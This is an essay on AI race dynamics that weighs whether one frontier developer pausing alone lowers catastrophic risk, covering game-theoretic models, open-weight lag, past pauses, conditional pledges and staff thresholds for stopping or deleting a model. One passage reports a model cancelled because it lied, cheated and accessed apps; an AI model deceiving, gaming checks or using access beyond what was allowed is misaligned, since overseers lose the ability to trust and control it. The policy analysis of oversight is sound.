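The argument is stronger when the company that stops is unusually careful. If its own risk is 1% and its rivals' is 2.5% each, the total is again about 5.9%. Its departure lowers the total only to 4.9%, and the benefit disappears if each rival's risk then rises from 2.5% to 3%. This is close to the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause. That reason depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, which any company would find convenient to believe about itself.

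### Would fear of catastrophe restrain the rivals?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues mathematically that companies might not slow down as the possible disaster gets worse. Suppose the first company to deploy an extremely powerful system wins a prize worth 100, the other company gets nothing, and the system has a 10% chance of ruining them both. The company that deploys first can expect a gain of 90, minus its expected loss from the ruin. If it waits and the other deploys, it can expect only the same loss. Deploying first is therefore better by 90, however terrible the ruin would be. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which companies deploy even though they expect to lose overall.

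The logic is sound but needs three strong assumptions: the rival is about to deploy whatever happens, waiting doesn't make a catastrophe less likely, and the runner-up gets almost nothing. The second is false in the example of the three developers, where each one that stops removes some risk. The third doesn't describe the AI industry so far. OpenAI claimed the lead with GPT-6 Astra in September, but by 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Neither company collapsed when it was behind. The race for a superintelligence might be different, but nobody can observe that yet.

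Other models, with different assumptions, give more hopeful results. Tan discusses one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two players can keep cooperating if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The players in that model choose before the race begins, whereas in Tan's model they are already racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers countries and finds that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest when the potential harm from an unaligned superintelligence outweighs what the country expects to gain from the race. It uses a 15% chance of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers.

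Tan predicts that smaller disasters will fail to slow the race, and recent events can begin to test this. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training and the heads of several companies called for a slower pace. That is more restraint than the model predicts. But none of those companies left the race, and OpenAI was soon releasing models again.

### How long a lead lasts

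A developer thinking about a pause needs to know how soon others will reach its current level. The best public figures are for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raschka finds that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. In a May analysis, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for the period from January 2026.

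The lag may be longer than these scores suggest. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see beforehand. Developers also have unreleased models stronger than any in the public rankings. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of pressures including export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

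Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models differ slightly for hacking, the danger that has caused the most trouble so far. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found the lag had shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6–7 months in October.

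A leading developer therefore has between three and ten months before people can download a model comparable to its current one. Its lead over its closest commercial rival may be only weeks, since the leading company changed between September and December.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without the same safeguards. A pause by the leader would shorten the lag, but this wouldn't necessarily hurt defenders, because when open-weight models reach today's level depends on how fast their makers work, not on whether the leader has moved further ahead. If those makers rely on distillation, a pause could even slow them down, because they would have no stronger model to learn from.

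### What rivals did after earlier delays

The few past delays give neither side much support. OpenAI paused after the July attack and Anthropic didn't, but no public evidence shows that Anthropic sped up in response.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September is a poor test of whether one company acting alone can change its competitors' plans. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before. Competitors saw OpenAI skip one launch in a busy month, which gave them little reason to change course.

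Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models is more interesting because Anthropic was near the front when it began. According to Mowshowitz, the company's October share filing indicated that, apart from bringing in embedded evaluators, it would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later it paused general release by itself. Amazon published Ergo's weights the next day, but a model of that kind takes much longer than a day to train, so the pause can't have been the reason for building it. It will take months to see whether the pause affected other companies' plans.

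No documented case shows a delay by one frontier developer leading its rivals to speed up or to halt as well. Rivals have, however, copied less demanding measures. Other companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and OpenAI promised access for outside evaluators on the same day as Amodei's proposal.

Scientists in another field have jointly halted research. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where researchers broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming. But no group had to stop alone, the halt lasted less than a year, and the scientists had far less money at stake than an AI company has today.

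### What a leader can do by continuing

A company that stays at the front of AI development can study dangerous behaviour in the most capable models instead of guessing about it from weaker ones. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* lists other benefits for its hypothetical developer. The developer can publish clear examples of models misbehaving, use strong models for safety research and give the results to competitors. It also has more money, computing power and influence over governments. But each impressive new model puts more pressure on everyone else, a drawback that companies mention less often.

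These benefits don't justify racing indefinitely. Under the essay's plan, the developer would race only until AI software research was three times faster, which, at a guess, would make overall progress about 1.5 times faster. Anthropic has already told investors that it met its threshold for automated research, which can mean that it expects overall progress to double in speed. By the essay's measure, the time for a careful developer to race may be ending or already over. The essay also assumed in early 2025 that there would be little political will to coordinate, but several company leaders have since asked for limits.

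A developer can also promise to stop only if its rival does. In the prisoner's dilemma, two rivals would both be better off if they both stopped, but each gains by continuing whatever the other does. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that an unconditional promise doesn't solve this problem but a conditional one can. If a company promises to stop no matter what, its rival gains by continuing. Making the promise conditional on the rival stopping too removes the rival's chance to continue unopposed. Some American states have made a similar promise to give their electoral votes for president to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have agreed to do the same.

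A developer could publicly promise to halt training above a stated size for three months once two named rivals signed the same pledge. It would need advice on antitrust law and a way to check that the rivals had stopped, but it wouldn't need to wait for governments to adopt any of the proposed coordinated limits.

### How many people should have to agree

The number of people who must agree should depend on what a mistake would cost. In the example of the ten employees, we again assume that one model in 100 is dangerous. Missing a dangerous model causes $10 billion of damage, briefly stopping a safe one costs $100,000, and deleting a safe one costs $1 billion. The table gives the expected cost of mistakes over 100 models, assuming that either stopping or deleting a dangerous model would prevent the damage.

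| Staff who must agree | Cost of mistakes with a brief stop | Cost of mistakes with deletion |
|---|---|---|
| One | $5 million | $39.7 billion |
| Two | $18 million | $8.5 billion |
| Three | $123 million | $1.3 billion |
| Four | $548 million | $650 million |
| Five | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |

With these numbers, one person should be able to order a brief stop, and four should have to agree before anyone deletes a model. Different numbers would change how many people have to agree, but steps that are harder to undo would usually still require more of them.

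If one person can stop a model, the others can examine the evidence while it isn't running, so waiting for them before deleting it adds little danger. Someone who fears extinction could object that $10 billion is far too low for a danger that could kill everyone, and that with a high enough figure the table would let one person delete a model too. That would follow only if deletion were the only way to prevent the disaster. If a thief is already inside the company's network, however, a small group should be able to encrypt the weights and take them offline at once, which the company can still reverse.

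A company could let anyone who supervises a model stop it for a day. Three people from different teams could keep it stopped until independent directors had seen the evidence. Deleting the model would require a majority of the board and the agreement of at least one qualified outsider, because directors who all rely on the same internal report may make the same mistake.

The same rule should apply to steps that increase danger. AISI warns that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Any one of many developers can publish such weights, so the least worried of them decides for everyone. A developer should need more agreement, including from people outside the company, to publish them than to withhold them.

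When a company pauses alone, the size of its lead helps determine how easily it can reverse the pause. A pause much shorter than the lead is fairly easy to undo, and the company doesn't need its rivals' permission. A pause long enough for several rivals to overtake it may be permanent in practice, because the company could lose the staff and money it would need to catch up. A developer with a three-month lead could therefore pause for a month on its own authority, and spend that month asking its rivals for the conditional promises that would make a longer pause worthwhile.
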